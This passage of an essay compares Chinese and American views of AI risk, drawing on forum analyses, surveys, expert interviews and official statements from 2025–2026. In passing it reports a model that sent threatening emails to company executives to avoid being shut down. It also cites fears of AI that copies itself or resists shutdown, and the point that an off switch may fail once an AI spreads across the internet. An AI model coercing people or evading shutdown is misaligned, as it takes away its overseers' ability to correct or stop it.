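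By September 2026 alarm was far more visible in the West. Coxon's post on X had more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. But many people in the West were skeptical, like the Zhihu users who called such talk tired alarmism. Many saw Hubinger's post as a public relations blunder, or as fear marketing before Anthropic's stock market listing. *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* (Lin, 2026) reported that President Trump dismissed the warnings as a sick conspiracy.

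Chinese readers saw the same news. 新浪财经's *AI几年内可毁灭人类？* (2026) carried a report with the hashtag "researcher warns AI may destroy humanity in 2030". But most of the Chinese engineers and AI safety specialists Lin interviewed told her that they knew about existential risks but saw loss of control as an American problem for now, and that they cared more about catching up with American models.

### Which harms come first?

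Qi and colleagues used software to sort the Reddit comments into 232 topics. The largest, with 1,488 comments, was whether AI could be conscious or intelligent. Job automation came tenth, with 581. None of the ten largest topics was about extinction, although the Center for AI Safety published its statement shortly before the collection ended. Those ten topics cover only 29% of the comments, so extinction may have come up in the rest.

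The fears that Axios listed in September 2026 were much more dramatic: biological weapons, crippling cyberattacks, and AI that copies itself, resists shutdown or improves itself too fast for people to follow. Axios added that Americans were already souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres.

Jobs have remained the main worry in China. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* cites a 2025 *People's Daily* report in which 71.59% of young respondents were concerned about good jobs and the effect of AI. In a Tencent survey of more than 3,000 internet users that September, nearly 80% feared that AI would devalue their skills. Complaints about data centres barely appear on the Chinese internet. ChinaTalk attributes this to the United States building many more of them and to Chinese homeowners having few legal means to stop one.

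Chinese officials have their own order of priorities for AI risks. In an essay written during the September alarm, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, put threats to social stability first, such as deepfakes and influence operations, followed by cyberattacks. Thorbecke (2026) pointed out in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that he did not mention extinction.

### What do writers argue from?

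Zhihu writers in the early sample drew on films and Marxist theory, and by 2025 many were arguing about national rivalry. People on LessWrong and AI researchers on X more often estimate the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, which they call "p(doom)". Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%.

Axios noted that people inside an AI lab may use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it as if Boeing's head of safety had given a new plane a 10% chance of crashing. Nobody has measured p(doom) the way engineers measure failure rates. It is easier to ask what an explicit number is based on than to ask the same of a reference to *The Matrix*, but the number may have no better basis.

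Experts in the two countries also start from different assumptions about AI. In an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that Americans fit every safety incident and every solved mathematics problem into a story about whether AGI is close. He thinks that China's leaders, who see AI as a help to many industries, judge new evidence without fitting it into that story. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to come through contact with the physical world, especially through robots. That expectation is a reason to doubt the rapid, software-driven progress described in "AI 2027". Neither Sheehan nor Qian was describing Zhihu users.

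The contrast between Chinese science fiction and Western argument is easy to exaggerate. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's editor, told Thompson that Western AI developers have taken much of their vision from science fiction they read when young, such as Iain M. Banks's novels, though he called this "sort of a hot take".

Formal arguments circulate in Chinese too. A WeChat article republished in 虎嗅网's *Anthropic研究员辞职 批评AI安全竞赛 两家公司均未负责任行事* (2026) used the prisoner's dilemma to explain Coxon's resignation. Each company fears that if it slows down, a less careful rival will take the lead, so none of them slows down, even if all would be safer if they all did. As evidence, the article cited a change in Anthropic's own policy. In 2023 the company promised to pause training if the risks became too high. In February 2026 it changed the policy, promising to delay development only if it was in the lead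 and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Rivalry shapes the American debate as well. Thompson often hears people in AI reason that the United States must slow down, that it can't unless China does, and that China won't. They treat China as a reason to keep going, while many Chinese commentators see American hostility as a reason to distrust anyone who asks China to stop. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Lin that Amodei's call for China to slow down looks hypocritical in China, since he supports the export controls that already hold the country back. Zhihu users had similarly objected to the anti-China framing of "AI 2027".

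### Does the talk feed a movement?

In the West, online debate about AI risk is tied to organisations that try to act on it. LessWrong overlaps with effective altruism, and non-profits wrote the two open letters of 2023. During the alarm of September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called senators to a briefing on the dangers of AI. In the same week Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board and safety committee. He expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment. Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano were all insiders, so the episode is weak evidence that ordinary forum users can change policy.

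No comparable movement is known to have grown out of Zhihu. Distaste for effective altruism may be part of the reason, but politics probably matters more. China's legal trade unions, with roughly 300 million members on paper, all belong to one state-run federation. When workers in Shenzhen tried to organise independently in 2018, the authorities jailed people. Selena Guo, a policy researcher, told ChinaTalk that most people fear falling behind others who learn AI skills first. ChinaTalk concludes that this anxiety leads them to compete with fellow workers instead of acting together.

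Complaints do sometimes reach the government. State media once likened opponents of self-driving taxis to the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines, but later took a softer tone. In April 2026 a Hangzhou court ruled for a man whose employer said AI could do his work, cut his monthly pay from 25,000 yuan to 15,000, and fired him when he refused the cut. He won more than 260,000 yuan, and the authorities publicised the case as an example to others. People worried about extinction cannot sue as he did, because the harm they fear has not happened.

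### What do opinion surveys show?

Surveys find that people in China are much more positive about AI than Americans are. The first row below comes from KPMG's 2025 survey of 47 countries, as reported in The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026). The other figures appear in Qian's Asterisk essay *China's Last Bus*.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of AI outweigh its risks (KPMG, 2025) | 69% | 35% |
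| AI is more beneficial than harmful (Stanford AI Index, 2026) | over 85% | under 45% |
| Willing to trust AI's output at work (KPMG, 2025) | 73% | 52% |
| Intentionally use AI (KPMG, 2025) | 88% | 48% |

In April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 1,028 students there and at Tsinghua University, China's two most prestigious universities. About 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, and only 7.49% thought the harms could outweigh the benefits. But 60.7% did not believe AI would be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated.

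The students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults also ranked AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them almost the same question. Chinese and American answers differed more clearly on whether AI might threaten humanity's existence. When asked this directly, 17% of the students agreed. In a YouGov poll that asked 1,000 American adults a similar question, 17% thought extinction by AI very likely and another 27% somewhat likely.

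The surveys and the early sample of Zhihu posts can both be right, even though they seem to conflict. KPMG surveyed people whether or not they had written about AI, while the Zhihu sample includes only people who chose to write. Suppose 69 of every 100 people think AI's benefits outweigh its risks and 31 do not. If each of the 31 is three times as likely to post as each of the 69, the 31 will write 57% of the posts.

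A person can also be both hopeful and cautious. About 35% of the students favoured a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems. Since about 80% expected more good than harm, at least 15% must have held both views. Such a student would count as an optimist in a survey but might write a Zhihu answer entirely about risk. The survey and the Zhihu sample also come from different periods. The sample ends two years before ChatGPT, when few people had used an AI that could hold a conversation.

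### Why are Chinese respondents so positive?

One explanation, according to the New York Times, is that AI is useful in everyday life. Driverless taxis run in more than a dozen Chinese cities, medical chatbots help patients avoid queues, and most of the leading Chinese models are free. The high rate of use fits this explanation. But Qian thinks much of the enthusiasm is fear of missing the "last bus", a phrase she takes from the anthropologist Xiang Biao. In 2026 thousands of people queued outside technology companies to have an AI agent called OpenClaw installed on their phones. Someone who believes they must master AI to stay employed can honestly tell a pollster that it is beneficial.

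Those queues also suggest that state promotion can't be the only reason for enthusiasm about AI, because the government had repeatedly warned that OpenClaw was a security risk. But promotion has had some effect. The government wants AI to reach 90% of society by 2030, and some parents told The New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because they trusted the state to keep out anything harmful.

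The same trust may weaken fear of a takeover. According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by cutting its power, shutting down the internet and detaining whoever was responsible. In an interview reported by 许 in *AI如“外星心智”降临地球！辞职帖获破亿浏览后Anthropic前研究员接受采访*, Coxon gave the main objection, that an off switch may stop working once an AI can spread itself across the internet. An internet shutdown in China would not stop copies running abroad.

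Memories of fast growth can encourage either optimism or anxiety. The technology writer Afra Wang recalls that her grandmother once walked five hours to buy a clock, and now has delivery drones flying over her flat. But by the end of 1999, more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs in the reforms behind that growth, many of them in the northeast. If good memories explain the optimism, pollsters should find less of it in the northeast and among people who came of age as growth slowed. Tencent's researchers did find more anxiety about work among younger people, though the students of 2024 were mostly hopeful.

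National pride helps explain why a hashtag about overseas praise for Seedance 2.0, a Chinese video generator, was popular. That pride may also make American warnings look like an attempt to hold China back. Chinese technologists also give a humbler reason for their calm. Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, said Chinese AI might not yet be powerful enough to create the catastrophic risks that worry American companies, and Lin found this view widespread in the industry. If that is the reason, the calm should fade as Chinese models catch up. Lin notes that AI agents from both Chinese and American laboratories had caused security breaches in the two months before Amodei's appeal.

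Censorship and self-censorship probably hide some complaints about accidents and jobs. Censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and self-censorship must hide more. But neither explains the lack of extinction fear well, since Chinese outlets widely reported Coxon's warning. Both also affect signed posts on Zhihu more than answers to an anonymous survey, although some survey respondents may be careful too.

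### What kinds of doubt have appeared?

*PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) collects doubts about AI from Chinese officials, scholars and business leaders. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed programme to develop AGI, called the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance". The chief engineer of the national internet regulator thought large models were still far from useful as production tools. The economist Nie Huihua said AI benefits business owners, not workers. Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI.

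Most of these people doubted that AI would deliver what its promoters promised. Such doubts make an AI takeover seem less likely, which puts them closer to the "semi-science fiction" answers on Zhihu than to Coxon's alarm. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, was an exception. He spoke of "existential risks" and cited a model that had sent threatening emails to company executives to avoid being shut down.

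The Chinese government has also moved some way towards the Western concern. In September 2026 it rejected a slowdown on American terms and released an updated AI risk framework, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that the framework warns of a possible "self-accelerating trend" in AI. AI that speeds up its own development also drives the takeover in "AI 2027".
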